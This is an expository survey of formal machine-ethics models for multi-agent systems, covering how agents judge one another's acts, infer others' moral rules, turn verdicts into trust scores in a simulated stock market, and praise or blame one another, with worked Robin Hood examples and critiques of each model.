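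Using the other agent's beliefs can also make the verdict harsher. Suppose Little John gives to Paul, who he thinks is rich. Robin's blind verdict is "ethical", because Robin would also give to Paul. If Robin uses Little John's beliefs, the verdict is "unethical", because by those beliefs Little John gave to a rich man instead of a poor one. The second verdict seems better, at least if the judge wants to know what kind of agent it is dealing with.

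The model cannot assess whether the judged agent ought to have known better. It takes Little John's belief about Peter's finances as given, so the verdict is the same whether he looked into them carefully or believed the first story he heard. An agent that avoids finding out inconvenient facts would therefore get favorable verdicts under situation-aware judgment.

### Acts that are merely permissible

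Robin's program has only two verdicts, whereas people usually distinguish between what someone must do, may do and must not do. Robin has eleven possible acts, and if Little John performs any of them except giving to Paul, the blind verdict is "unethical". Courting Marian or giving to her gets the same verdict as robbing her.

Boissier and colleagues also reach this result in their discussion, so it is not just an accident of the code. They consider a version of Robin who can either give to a poor peasant or court Marian. He wants to do both, and no moral rule forbids either. They conclude that courting Marian is unethical if he can give to the peasant and ethical if he can't. On this view, an agent acts unethically whenever it does something harmless while a better act is available, a standard few people could meet for long.

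One defence is that Cointe and colleagues treat "right" as a comparative term. "Unethical" then means "not among the best options", which fairly describes a gift to Peter if Paul is the one in need. But a judge designed to punish bad conduct, one of the uses they had in mind, has to determine whether an act was wrong, and falling short of the best option is a poor test of that.

A better reply is that the model already computes what a more lenient judge would need. As Bonnet describes it, each principle marks an act as permissible or not, and the judgment function then keeps the acts that best satisfy the ranked principles. The verdict rules use only this final selection. In Robin's own table, the principle nR permits all eleven of his possible acts, including giving to Peter. If the program used nR to decide what is permissible and the full ranking to decide what is best, Robin could report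 that Little John's gift was permissible but not what he would have done. He would have to say the same about robbing Marian, though, because none of his printed rules forbids it.

The rule for selecting rightful acts changed in the 2017 version of the program. In the same simplified notation as before, it became:

```
outranked(P,X) :- approves(P,X), above(Q,P), approves(Q,Y),
                  not approves(P,Y).
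```

Under the new last condition, a higher principle Q overrides P only if Q approves some act that P does not. Cointe and colleagues used this rule for agents choosing their own trades, but in Robin's table it makes all eleven acts rightful. Since nR approves every act, no higher principle can approve one that nR rejects, so nothing overrides nR. Little John's gift to Peter and robbing Marian then both pass even a blind judgment. Probably nobody intended this. Using one set of rightful acts for both choosing and judging is awkward, because an agent that must choose needs a short list, while one judging others can use a longer one.

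Boissier and colleagues relax the verdict another way, at the level of the good. They rank the moral valuations, with "moral" above "amoral" and "amoral" above "immoral", and let the judge set a threshold. With the threshold at "amoral", harmless acts can pass if the judge has a rule that rates them as amoral.

A judge could also use a finer scale than the usual three categories of forbidden, neutral and obligatory. *Deontic Counteridenticals and the Design of Ethically Correct Intelligent Agents* (Bringsjord, Ghosh and Payne-Joyce, 2016), a paper about "if I were you" reasoning, describes a hierarchy that Bringsjord had proposed the year before. It adds two categories for supererogatory acts, which are good beyond what duty requires, and two for suberogatory acts, which are bad but not forbidden. In the accompanying logic, one can prove that a supererogatory act is not obligatory and a suberogatory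 act is not forbidden. A judge using this scale could criticise an agent for being mean without accusing it of breaking a rule.

### The consistent villain

Knowing more about the judged agent does not always improve a moral verdict. Suppose Prince John holds that taxing the poor is moral, wants to be rich and ranks his principles accordingly. When he taxes Paul, Robin judges the act immoral by his own rules. If Robin replaces all his knowledge with Prince John's, the tax is among the rightful acts, so Robin judges it moral.

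Cointe and colleagues mention a "hedonic" agent, which has no moral rules and whose only principle is to satisfy its desires. Anything it wants and can do is rightful by its own ethics, so it passes when judged by them. Any agent that can choose only acts it has judged ethical will also pass, unless it malfunctions or the judge's copy of its knowledge is wrong or out of date. This is because a fully informed judge repeats the same computation with the same inputs and must reach the same result.

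Full judgment therefore tests whether an agent is consistent, and Cointe and colleagues rightly gave it a modest purpose. In 2016 they said it was useful for checking another agent's behaviour against what the judge knows of its theories of the good and the right. In 2017 they described it as a check on conformity to a publicly declared ethics. Such a check is useful because it exposes an agent that professes generosity but robs the poor. An agent that openly declares bad principles and follows them would pass, but its declaration would still warn others what to expect.

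The judge can also use more than one kind of judgment. Prince John passes the full judgment but fails the situation-aware one, in which Robin uses Prince John's beliefs and desires but keeps his own moral rules. From these two results, Robin can conclude that Prince John acts consistently on a moral code that Robin rejects. Even before Prince John has taxed anyone, Robin could also check their two theories of the good for contradictions.

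An agent can also judge another by a standard that belongs to neither of them. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Éthique collective dans les systèmes multi-agents*, draw on research about human organisations to distinguish guilt from shame. People avoid guilt by keeping to their own ethics, and avoid shame by keeping to the ethics of their group. A villain who keeps to their own ethics may still have broken the group's. But someone must then choose which group's ethics to apply. In an example from Boissier and colleagues, Robin and Little John found the Merry Men to rob the rich, and the Sheriff of Nottingham recruits soldiers to enforce a ban on all stealing. Little John's robberies are acceptable to the Merry Men but a crime to the Sheriff's organisation.

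### Learning what another agent's ethics are

All the informed kinds of judgment require the judge to have the other agent's beliefs or moral knowledge. Cointe and colleagues' 2016 model does not cover how the judge obtains them. Boissier and colleagues consider two ways, direct communication and observation, and argue that observation has to be the basis because agents cannot always communicate.

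A major advantage of communication is that stating a rule makes its scope explicit. For example, Friar Tuck can tell Little John that stealing from anyone is immoral. But Little John must trust him, and the two must mean the same thing by "stealing" and "immoral". The model assumes a shared vocabulary of values and valuations but does not guarantee that agents tell the truth about themselves.

An observer can count how often another agent's acts comply with a given rule, and if the proportion is high, assume that the agent follows it. Boissier and colleagues show the limits of this with two rules:

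- M2: stealing from a poor agent is immoral.
- M5: stealing from any agent is immoral.

Little John holds M2 and Friar Tuck holds M5. Anyone who complies with M5 also complies with M2, so if Tuck never steals, he complies with both. Little John cannot tell from Tuck's compliance alone that Tuck's rule is more general than his own. He may conclude that they share a rule, and so not expect Tuck to object when he robs a rich abbot.

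To tell the rules apart, Little John needs to see what Tuck does when he could rob someone rich. Suppose Little John estimates that an agent who objects only to robbing the poor (M2) would take one such chance in five. If Tuck passes up ten independent chances, the probability of his doing so is $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11, under M2, and 1 under M5 if he always obeys it. This favours M5, the general rule, by about nine to one. Observing Tuck when he could rob the poor does not help distinguish the rules, because both predict that he will refrain.

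The conclusion depends on the figure of one in five, which is a guess about Tuck's desires. In the 2016 program, Friar Tuck wants to stay poor, so he might leave the rich alone to avoid becoming rich himself, even if he has no moral objection to robbing them. The right figure would then be close to zero, and we would learn almost nothing about his rules from ten missed chances, or even a hundred.

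When Friar Tuck sees Little John rob a rich agent, he can infer only that something differs between them. Boissier and colleagues suggest he can infer that their moral rules and ethical principles differ. But Little John may believe that stealing is always immoral and rank his desires above his duties, or he may think he is recovering his own property. An observer can learn little about Robin's ranking even from his choice to give to Paul, since half of all possible rankings lead to the same gift under lexicographic comparison.

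The observer must also decide when to revise its beliefs about the other agent. If Little John robs a rich agent, he becomes rich for a while. Boissier and colleagues think Robin should not immediately treat him as rich, because Little John's ethics will lead him to give the money away. In the 2016 program, Robin wants to rob anyone rich, so an immediate update would make his friend a desirable target.

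### "If I were you"

The different kinds of judgment resemble different readings of "if I were you", which may mean "if I were in your position, with my own values" or "if I had your values too". Philosophers and linguists use the term "counteridentical" for conditionals like this, which imagine one individual to be another. Bringsjord and colleagues report that the psychologist Paul Meehl asked which properties of the two individuals should carry over in a counteridentical. Cointe and colleagues in effect give several answers to this question and name each one.

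Bringsjord and colleagues study deontic counteridenticals, which are conditionals about what someone would be obliged to do if they were someone else, such as "If you were an assassin for the Mafia, you would be obliged to quit." They want a quick way to give machines moral guidance. Their laboratory had previously written out an agent's obligations in formal logic, which they describe as laborious. They hope an agent could instead observe a well-behaved colleague, reason that in the colleague's place it would be obliged to refrain from some act, and then refrain from it.

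An agent should not imitate just anyone, so they add a test. Agents $X$ and $Y$ match if nothing $X$ believes contradicts anything $Y$ believes. In symbols, the match fails if $X$ believes some $m$, $Y$ believes some $n$, and

$$m \land n \rightarrow \bot$$

where $\bot$ is a contradiction. If somebody tells $X$ "if you were $Y$, you would do this" and the two match, $X$ is obliged to do it.

The demonstration used three simulated agents, each with a terminally ill patient who meets the conditions for voluntary euthanasia. Agent N1 believes that it must never kill anyone, and gives its patient medicine. N2 supports voluntary euthanasia and gives a lethal dose. N3 believes that people may treat their bodies as they please as long as the motive is self-preservation, and it has no settled view on killing others.

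A user tells N3 that if it were N2, it would have given the lethal dose. A theorem prover compares N2's beliefs with N3's. N2's beliefs imply that a patient in this condition ought to consent to die, which contradicts the implication of N3's beliefs that nobody can be obliged to do something that leads to their own death, so N3 does nothing. The user then says that if N3 were N1, it would have given medicine. The prover finds no contradiction between the beliefs of N1 and N3, and N3 hands over the pill.

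Robin takes on Little John's knowledge to judge what Little John did, whereas N3 keeps its own beliefs and uses another agent as a guide to what it should do. N3 declines to copy N2 but never concludes that N2 acted wrongly. The match test gives some protection against a consistent villain, because an agent with firm principles will not copy someone whose principles contradict its own.

An agent with few principles has much less protection. The test requires only that beliefs don't contradict, so an agent with no relevant beliefs matches everybody and must do whatever the user says a villain would have done. Even in the demonstration's successful match, N1's belief that it must not kill does not imply that it should give medicine, which comes from the user's sentence.

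The test can also be too strict. Bringsjord and colleagues say that the beliefs compared should be relevant to the act, but their formula does not separate moral beliefs from factual ones. Robin believes that Peter is rich and Little John believes that Peter is poor, so their beliefs do not match under the formula, and Robin could not learn from Little John's example even if they agreed about every moral rule. The model of Cointe and colleagues handles this case better because it stores beliefs about the situation separately from moral knowledge, so a judge can replace one without the other.

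## Trading agents that turn judgments into trust

Judging a single gift gives little evidence about whether to deal with an agent again. A stock market provides much more evidence because traders act often and in public. It also suits a model in which agents hold different moral codes. Cointe and colleagues point out that an investment fund's ethical quality depends partly on the observer's values, whereas anyone can measure its returns.

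A trading policy can cover what to trade, or how and with whom to trade. The manager of an Islamic fund might exclude companies that sell prohibited goods, and might also prefer to deal with other Islamic agents. That preference requires judging other traders. In the first market simulation by Cointe and colleagues, in 2016, agents judged only their own options.

### The 2016 market

Three kinds of agent traded on the simulated market. Ten random traders for each asset placed orders at random prices and volumes to imitate the noise of a real market. Eight speculators followed a trading strategy and had no ethics. Two ethical agents used the same strategy to work out which trades they desired and then ran the ethical judgment process on their options. Each agent started with a random portfolio worth about 500 euros.

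The strategy compares an asset's average price over the last 20 minutes with its average over the last 40. If the shorter average is higher, the agent's goal is to buy, and otherwise it is to sell. The goal reverses when the price is more than two standard deviations from its recent average, on the assumption that the trend is about to turn.

Buyers and sellers trade through an order book, a list of waiting orders sorted by price. If an agent offers 13 shares and a buyer is waiting for 8 at that price, the agent sells 8 and the remaining 5 join the list.

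The ethical agents held one broad value, the environment, with three narrower values under it: promoting renewable energy, environmental reporting and fighting climate change. Their value supports connected these values to trades:

- Trading shares in a nuclear energy producer betrays the promotion of renewable energy.
- Trading shares in a nuclear energy producer promotes the fight against climate change.
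- Trading shares in a company with the FSC label, a certificate for responsible forestry, promotes environmental reporting.

A moral rule made it moral to act in line with the value "environment" or any value under it. The programmers also gave the agents the beliefs that EDF, the French national energy producer, makes nuclear energy and that Legrand, which makes electrical equipment, has the FSC label.

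The agent infers from these statements that trading Legrand is moral. It also infers that trading EDF is both moral, because nuclear power helps against climate change, and immoral, because it goes against promoting renewable energy. Environmentalists disagree about nuclear power on these grounds. The agent's theory of the good includes both considerations, and the agent uses its theory of the right to resolve the conflict.

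The two agents had three ethical principles, each of which required a trade to be possible and not immoral. In order of preference, these were a "perfect" principle (the trade is also desirable and moral), a "desire" principle (it is also desirable) and a "duty" principle (it is also moral and not undesirable). The table applies them to possible trades. The agents have no moral rules about Accor, a hotel company.

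| Trade | Perfect | Desire | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legrand, desired | yes | yes | yes |
| Legrand, neither desired nor undesired | no | no | yes |
| Accor, desired | no | yes | no |
| EDF, desired | no | no | no |

All three principles reject immoral trades, so one betrayed value is enough to rule out EDF. The agents would still refuse EDF if we removed the value of fighting climate change. If we removed the value of promoting renewable energy instead, EDF would be as attractive as Legrand.

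Cointe and colleagues published the portfolio of one ethical agent, which they describe as representative. The agent never traded EDF and traded Legrand most. It also traded other shares for profit, and they say this was because no moral trade was possible at those times.

The ban on trading EDF shares also covered selling, so an agent that received them in its starting portfolio had to keep them. A human manager with the same objections to nuclear power would probably want to sell. To allow that, the programmer would have to treat buying and selling differently.

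### A larger run

In 2017 Cointe and colleagues reported ten half-hour runs with 50 random traders, 10 speculators and 10 ethical agents. The published totals include no trades in EDF, so they evidently cover only the ethical agents. Of 52,416 purchases and sales, 25,232 were in Legrand (just under half), 15,014 in Accor and 12,170 in AB Science. An agent with no preference among these three companies might make about a third of its trades in each, so the FSC label seems to have mattered. The speculators' totals would be a better comparison than my estimate of a third, but the article does not give them.

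More than half of the trades still went to companies with no moral claim on the agents, and the code may be partly responsible. Under the article's judgment rule, the one that would make all eleven of Robin's acts rightful, the perfect principle can never override the desire principle, because every trade that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. A profitable trade in Accor can therefore remain rightful while a moral trade in Legrand is available. (The article also puts an Aristotelian principle at the top of the ranking, which might override the desire principle in some situations.)

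### From verdicts on trades to an image

Cointe and colleagues suggested that agents that judge other traders could help an authority monitor a market, or help a fund follow a policy of cooperating only with ethical traders. Boissier and colleagues described a model for this in *Building ethical collectives*. A version appeared in 2020 as the book chapter *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*.

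In the model, every agent receives a message when a trade goes through, and judges the agents on both sides of it. The judge checks two things:

- **Ethical conformity:** the trade belongs to the judge's set of rightful acts, $A_r$, at the time of the trade.
- **Moral conformity:** the judge's moral rules give the trade a valuation at or above a chosen threshold, such as "amoral" or "moral".

These judgments are normally blind. The judge can test moral conformity against any subset of its rules. An agent that trades only EDF always conforms to the rules about climate change but never to those about renewable energy. A judge can therefore hold several moral images of the same trader, but only one ethical image.

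Ethical conformity is a strange test for a market, because rightness depends partly on the judge's desires. Suppose the price of Legrand is rising, so the judge wants to buy, and one agent sells Legrand shares to another. The buyer did what the judge would have done, but the seller will usually fail the test because the judge did not want to sell. Yet both traded the same approved company, and nobody can buy without a seller. Moral conformity avoids this problem because it does not depend on whether the judge wanted the trade.

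To form an image, the judge sorts the observed acts into those that conform ethically, $EC^+$, and those that do not, $EC^-$. It then computes a weighted ratio:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{\alpha \in EC^+} weight(\alpha)}{\sum_{\alpha \in EC^+ \cup EC^-} weight(\alpha)}$$

The moral score has the same form. The weight of an act may reflect how long ago it happened, how serious its consequences were or some other criterion. The implementation labels scores below 0.4 "improper", scores of at least 0.4 but below 0.6 "neutral", and scores of 0.6 or above "congruent".

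Suppose a trader makes five trades and four of them conform. With equal weights, the score is 4/5, or 0.8, which is congruent. If the judge thinks the violation was serious and gives it a weight of 4, the score becomes 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, which is neutral. The violation would need a weight above 6 to make the trader improper. The implementation gives every trade the same weight, so minor and major violations count equally.

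The ratio does not reflect the amount of evidence behind it. A trader whose trades all conform scores 1, whether it has made one trade or a hundred. A trader with no record has no score, because the denominator is zero. Boissier and colleagues mention that other trust models use beta distributions, which can represent this kind of uncertainty. A simple version adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, so a trader with one conforming trade would score 2/3 and a trader with a hundred would score 101/102.

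The judge also has only completed trades as evidence, so an agent gets no credit for turning down chances to buy EDF, however many, and no blame for trying to buy it but finding no seller.

### From an image to trust

Boissier and colleagues define trust as a disposition to cooperate. A trust function takes another agent and returns yes or no. The moral version also takes a set of rules and a threshold, so a judge can trust a trader to be honest without trusting its environmental record. The model leaves the functions for programmers to define.

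In the implementation, the judge compares the label with a trust threshold. If the threshold is "congruent", the trader with a score of 0.8 earns trust and the one with 0.5 does not. If it is "neutral", both do. The plan that Boissier and colleagues print adds a trust belief when the label is high enough but does not remove it when the label falls, so an agent needs another plan to withdraw trust.

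Once a judge has trust beliefs, its moral knowledge can refer to them. For example, a value support might specify that delegating a task promotes responsibility only if the judge trusts the delegate ethically. Boissier and colleagues also suggest a moral rule against behaving dishonestly towards an agent one trusts to be honest. On its own, that rule doesn't protect newcomers, because nobody has had a chance to trust them yet.

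### Tolerance and forgiveness

An agent's moral rules can cover how it trusts others as well as how it judges them. Boissier and colleagues give the example that it is immoral to build trust without tolerance and forgiveness, an idea they take from a 1960 article on the ethics of trust by the philosopher H. J. N. Horsburgh.

A tolerant judge uses a low moral threshold until it has seen enough acts. For example, a judge might rate two of a trader's trades moral, two amoral and one immoral. With the threshold at "moral", only two of the five trades conform, and the score is 0.4, which counts as neutral. Lowering the threshold to "amoral" means four trades conform and raises the score to 0.8, which counts as congruent.

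*Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* gives some reason not to make such thresholds too lenient. In its model, members of a group decide whether to contribute to a shared benefit, and reputation affects how others treat them. Relaxed criteria made the reputation mechanism more stable but did not support cooperation when payoffs were low, whereas moderate criteria sustained it. The result does not show what threshold to use on a stock market.

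A forgiving judge gives more weight to recent acts. Suppose the weights of five trades, from oldest to newest, are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. If only the oldest trade was a violation, the score is 30/31, or about 0.97. If only the newest was a violation, the score is 15/31, or about 0.48. So a judge that forgives old offences in this way is also severe about recent ones, and a long good record does little to offset a new violation. If all the weights shrink at the same rate over time, the score stays the same until the offender makes new trades, so an offender cannot earn forgiveness just by waiting.

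Cointe and colleagues suggest that agents could hold other values about trust, including leniency, intransigence and loyalty. An agent can easily apply these to its own judging, but to apply them to another agent's, it would need to know that agent's thresholds and weights, which it can't see in that agent's trades.

### Three groups of traders and an accidental perfect score

Boissier and colleagues tested the model with three groups of ethical agents, each with a different theory of the good, alongside random traders. One ethical agent judged the others. Agents that shared the same ethics kept similar scores, and most other scores moved slowly towards a value that reflected the judged agent's behaviour. In a 2017 presentation of the model, with one market and six assets, Cointe and colleagues also reported that images converged to values consistent with the agents' ethical settings.

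The random traders were the exception. Each had to generate activity on a particular asset, and some scored exactly 0 and others exactly 1. Boissier and colleagues explain that, from the judge's point of view, some of these agents could do nothing moral and others could do nothing evil. If the judge approves of Legrand, a random trader that handles only Legrand conforms every time and gets a perfect score, even though it has no moral knowledge.

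These results also cast some doubt on what the scores measure. Boissier and colleagues call them ethical scores, and a judge's ethics takes its desires into account. A trader that buys and sells at random would therefore be unlikely to score exactly 1, even if it traded only Legrand, because it would often act against those desires. The scores seem to depend mainly on which company an agent trades, which would make them closer to moral scores.

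An accidental record may be good enough for some purposes. A fund whose only requirement is that its partners never handle nuclear shares can rely on a random trader confined to Legrand. But relying on that record becomes a problem when the trader's situation changes. Suppose the trader has made 100 conforming trades and its owner then assigns it to EDF. With equal weights, it would become neutral only at its 67th trade in EDF and improper only at its 151st.

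A judge could reduce the problem by counting only trades made when the agent had a real alternative, as Little John should when he tries to work out Friar Tuck's rules. In the market, a judge could at least notice when a trader has handled only one company and treat its score as evidence about that company alone.

Another remedy is to look at an agent's values as well as its record. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, propose this for new situations, where past conduct is little help. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the values that agents A and B consider relevant to an act, A's trust in B is:

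$$|V_A \cap V_B| - |V_A \perp V_B|$$

The first term counts the values A and B share, and the second counts A's values that conflict with at least one of B's. Two shared values and one conflict give a trust level of 1. The random trader has no values, so it gets 0, which distinguishes it from an agent that avoids nuclear shares on principle.

The formula assumes that A knows B's values, and it counts every value equally. It also leaves open whose values to count when an agent delegates on someone else's behalf. Chhogyal and colleagues imagine that A orders a red chair from B, a carpenter, who must find a painter, C. B can count only the values that all three share, add those that C shares with only A or only B, or ignore A's values. With one set of values for each agent, the three methods give C scores of −1, 0 and 1.

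### Whether trust improved cooperation

None of these market simulations measured the financial cost of ethical trading. In 2016 Cointe and colleagues said they could not yet determine that cost or how a population of ethical agents would affect a market. The random traders and simple strategy were there to create trading opportunities, and the 2017 article states that investment performance was not the aim.

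Boissier and colleagues report how the scores changed but not whether agents that used trust cooperated more, or chose better partners, than agents without it. Their market is poorly suited to testing this because the order book matches orders by price. An agent that distrusts the seller at the front of the queue can hold back its own order but cannot ask for a different seller. A better test would let agents choose whom to delegate tasks to, and compare the results with and without trust. Such a test could start from the market simulator, which can be downloaded from the *Software* page of ETHICAA, the project that funded the work.

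Nobody seems to have published a test of the weighted ratio. Delft University of Technology's record of the 2020 chapter shows only four Scopus citations. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) still describes a trust indicator based on ethical judgment as a long-term objective. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), language-model agents judge one another's conduct each turn and keep records of trust. They form an overall impression and label it as praise, condemnation or a wish to correct, so the results would not test that ratio.

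The closest evidence on whether judging others supports cooperation comes from the theory of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) evaluated 1,048,576 moral systems, each combining a strategy for acting with a norm for judging others as good or bad. They studied two-player games in which mutual cooperation is best for the pair, and asked which systems sustain cooperation and resist invasion by agents with other strategies.

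A cluster of 1,024 systems was both highly cooperative and highly stable. In all of them, agents in good standing cooperate with good partners and refuse to cooperate with bad ones, and under the norm, an agent is good if and only if it follows the strategy. When errors are rare, the only strategy that remains stable in every such game also requires an agent in bad standing to make amends by cooperating.

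The trading model meets part of this condition, because an agent uses the same moral knowledge to choose its own trades and to judge those of others. But its environmental rules concern companies, not trading partners, so a judge does not fault an agent for dealing with distrusted partners as long as it trades approved shares. Peña and colleagues found that a stable norm has to treat cooperation with bad partners as a fault, since otherwise agents that cooperate with everyone can spread. Adding the value support about delegating only to trusted agents would bring the trading model closer to such a norm.

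Peña and colleagues also assume that everyone shares one norm and one set of reputations, whereas each trading agent forms its own images of the others. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how private judgments can make disagreements spread. Disagreements could also spread among traders that have a rule about responsible delegation. If one judge trusts an agent and another does not, they will disagree about anyone who delegates a task to that agent, and then about anyone who delegates to the delegator.

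## Praise, blame and prejudice in societies of agents

The trading agents judge one another's trades but not one another's verdicts. In *Moral Systems of Agent Societies* (2016), the computer scientist Antônio Carlos da Rocha Costa describes societies in which praising or blaming someone is itself an act that others can praise or blame. He models his account on the legal theorist Hans Kelsen's account of law, so he specifies how a moral system is built and operates but leaves the content of its norms open.

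### Norms, facts, judgments and rules

Da Rocha Costa expresses moral knowledge in four kinds of proposition.

| Kind | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Moral norm | $prohib(Ag, Cnd)$, $oblig(Ag, Cnd)$ or $permit(Ag, Cnd)$ | Agents of class $Ag$ must not, must or may perform conducts of class $Cnd$ |
| Moral fact | $prfrm^t(b, c)$ | Agent $b$ performs conduct $c$ at time $t$ |
| Moral judgment | $asgn^t(a, f, v)$ | At time $t$, agent $a$ assigns the value $v$, praise or blame, to the fact $f$ |
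| Moral judgment rule | if … then $allowed[\ldots]$ | An agent may make a certain judgment when certain conditions hold |

There are two judgment rules, one for praise and one for blame. If $a$ is the judge, $b$ the judged agent, $c$ a conduct and $n$ a norm, they are:

$$\text{if } cmpl(c,n) \text{ and } prfrm^t(b,c), \text{ then } allowed[asgn^{t'}(a,\ prfrm^t(b,c),\ praise)]$$

$$\text{if } \neg cmpl(c,n) \text{ and } prfrm^t(b,c), \text{ then } allowed[asgn^{t'}(a,\ prfrm^t(b,c),\ blame)]$$

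The rules permit, but do not require, anyone to praise an agent for conduct that complies with a norm and to blame it for conduct that does not. They do not depend on what $b$ believed or intended, so an accidental violation is as open to blame as a deliberate one, unlike in models that make blame depend on intention. They also put no order on the times $t$ and $t'$, and a moral fact can concern something an agent is going to do, so a judge can blame an agent in advance.

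Praise and blame both depend on $cmpl$, the relation of compliance, which da Rocha Costa explicitly leaves undefined. Suppose one norm forbids stealing and another obliges everyone to give to the poor, and Robin Hood spends the afternoon courting Marian. Courting is not theft, so he seems to comply with the first norm, and anyone may praise him for it. Courting is not giving either, and if that counts as failing to comply with the second norm, anyone may also blame him for the same afternoon. Because conduct either complies with a norm or does not, each norm makes every act in the society open to praise or blame. A programmer could add a third, neutral case for norms that do not apply to the act, but would then have to say when a norm applies.

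Da Rocha Costa did not implement any of this, so there are no results to compare with those of later simulated societies, such as the hunter-gatherer society of Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in which language-model agents have differing moral dispositions.

### Judging a judgment

Each agent keeps its propositions in a moral model, which has five parts:

$$MMdl = (RAgs,\ MNrms,\ MJRls,\ MFcts,\ MJdgms)$$

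An agent's model consists of the agents and groups it is about, the norms valid in it, the judgment rules those agents and groups have adopted, the moral facts that involve them, and the judgments they have made. Each agent decides whom its model covers. The core of an agent's model of another agent is the set of norms it believes that other agent has adopted.

Suppose Robin's model starts with a norm against robbing the poor and the two judgment rules, but no facts or judgments. At time 1, Little John robs Paul. At time 2, Robin blames him for it. Robin's model gains three entries: Little John as an agent, the robbery as a fact, and Robin's blame as a judgment. Da Rocha Costa requires the judgment rule to be in the model already when Robin judges, but not when Little John acts, so Robin could adopt a rule after the robbery and then use it to condemn him.

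The set of judgments is a subset of the set of facts, which is how one judgment can become the object of another. Friar Tuck, for instance, may have a norm about judging. Cointe and colleagues suggest one that would fit: it is immoral to judge another agent's behaviour if you know that your own perception of it is unreliable. Tuck learns that Robin saw the robbery in poor light, and at time 3 he blames Robin. If we write $j_1$ for Robin's judgment and $j_2$ for Tuck's, then:

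$$j_1 = asgn^2(Robin,\ prfrm^1(John, rob),\ blame)$$

$$j_2 = asgn^3(Tuck,\ j_1,\ blame)$$

Tuck objects to the way Robin judged, and his objection can hold even if Little John is guilty. Marian could then judge Tuck for being pedantic, and the chain can continue as long as someone has a norm that covers the latest judgment.

### Conflict and contradiction

Da Rocha Costa distinguishes moral conflicts, which are between norms, from moral contradictions, which are between agents or groups. Two norms conflict if one permits or obliges conduct that the other forbids. Two agents or groups are in contradiction if their judgments clash because of such a conflict. Robin permits robbing the rich and the Sheriff of Nottingham forbids it, which is a conflict even if nobody ever robs anyone. It leads to a contradiction once Little John robs an abbot and Robin praises him while the Sheriff blames him.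 By this definition, Robin's earlier quarrel with Little John over the gift to Peter was not a moral contradiction, because they disagreed only about whether Peter was poor.

Robin and the Sheriff can both be right, in a sense, as long as each speaks only for himself. To explain how their disagreement becomes more serious, da Rocha Costa adapts a formal account of knowledge by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses. In their account, an external observer $O$ lists all the possible states of a system and determines what is true in each. An agent cannot tell some of these states apart. It knows $p$ in a given state if $p is true in that state and in every state the agent cannot distinguish from it. If Robin cannot tell an evening when Little John robbed Paul from one when Peter did, wearing a similar cloak, he does not know that Little John was the robber.

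Da Rocha Costa keeps the observer's list of states but gives each agent its own assignment of truth and falsehood. Robin can now "know", under his own assignment, something that is false under the observer's. Problems arise when an agent "externalizes" itself, meaning that it puts itself in the observer's place and treats what it knows under its own assignment as objectively true. If Robin and the Sheriff both do this, one claims that $p$ is objectively true and the other that $\neg p$ is, and each concludes that the other is objectively wrong. From the observer's point of view, at least one of them must be mistaken.

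The observer can settle a dispute about who robbed Paul, but it could settle a dispute about whether robbing the rich is permissible only by having a moral view of its own. Da Rocha Costa concedes that even the observer's complete description of the society depends on the observer's point of view. His formalism can therefore show that two agents contradict each other, but it does not supply a neutral judge between them. He raises the problem mainly for agent societies that act as intermediaries between human groups, because people express moral views too, and the agents have to cope with the resulting contradictions.

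### The Merry Men and the Sheriff's soldiers

Moral conflicts also arise between an agent and a group it belongs to. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier introduced the example of the Merry Men to explore this in *De l’intérêt de l’éthique collective pour les systèmes multi-agents* (2015), and returned to it in 2017 and 2018. The Merry Men and the Sheriff's soldiers each bring together agents whose ethics are already similar. In the 2015 version, the Sheriff's only moral rule is the ban on stealing, so he does not object when Prince John taxes a poor peasant, though Robin considers the tax immoral.

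Boissier and colleagues define the collective ethics of such a group as a set of moral rules and ethical principles that guides the choice of joint actions. The group may be a short-lived coalition or a lasting organisation. Its ethics can be explicit, with a written representation held by the organisation itself, or implicit in the similar ethics of its members. Implicit collective ethics emerge because agents prefer to work with others like themselves, and an outsider can detect them only from how the members act and judge.

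A group with an explicit code can make compliance a condition of joining or of some privilege. For example, it can let only agents that follow the code of medical ethics read patients' data. Two groups that publish their codes can also work out in advance where they will disagree. This is useful because the codes may lead to different conduct only in rare cases, which an observer could wait a long time to see. With an implicit code, the observer has the same difficulty with each member that Little John had in working out Friar Tuck's rules.

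Members could write an explicit code by pooling their individual ethics, or by arguing over proposals until they have a consistent set. Dissatisfied members could leave and copy the old code without the part they object to, although Cointe and colleagues note that the main difficulty is identifying that part. A group whose code has become inconsistent might split, and two groups with similar codes might merge.

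Friar Tuck is the test case for a member whose code differs from the group's. His code forbids all stealing, but he joins the Merry Men because he finds their ethics close enough to his own. Boissier and colleagues consider several ways for the two codes to coexist. The band might treat Tuck's rule as an exception, or revise its own code after asking newcomers about theirs. Tuck might set his ethics aside and adopt the band's. If neither side will change, he can restrict himself to acts that satisfy both codes, which here means giving to the poor.

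This last solution works because the Merry Men permit robbing the rich without obliging every member to do it. Da Rocha Costa counts it as a moral conflict whether one code permits or obliges what the other forbids, but only in the first case can a member satisfy both codes by abstaining. If the Merry Men obliged Tuck to rob, he would have to decide which code to follow. Cointe and colleagues suggest that an organisation should consider its members' individual ethics when it assigns roles. The Merry Men could put Tuck in charge of handing out the money, if his own rules allow him to distribute the proceeds of theft.

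These are position papers, and they leave the formal model of collective ethics to later work. Boissier and colleagues later analysed how coalitions form among agents with different values. They used hedonic games, in which agents have preferences over the groups they could belong to, and let each agent apply its own criterion for leaving a group. This analysis covers which agents group together, but not the codes of the resulting groups.

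### Judging Friar Tuck by his company

The Sheriff learns that Tuck has joined the Merry Men. Cointe and colleagues point out that he may now revise his judgment of Tuck, even though he has never seen Tuck steal. They present this as another way individual and collective ethics interact, and do not say whether the Sheriff would be justified.

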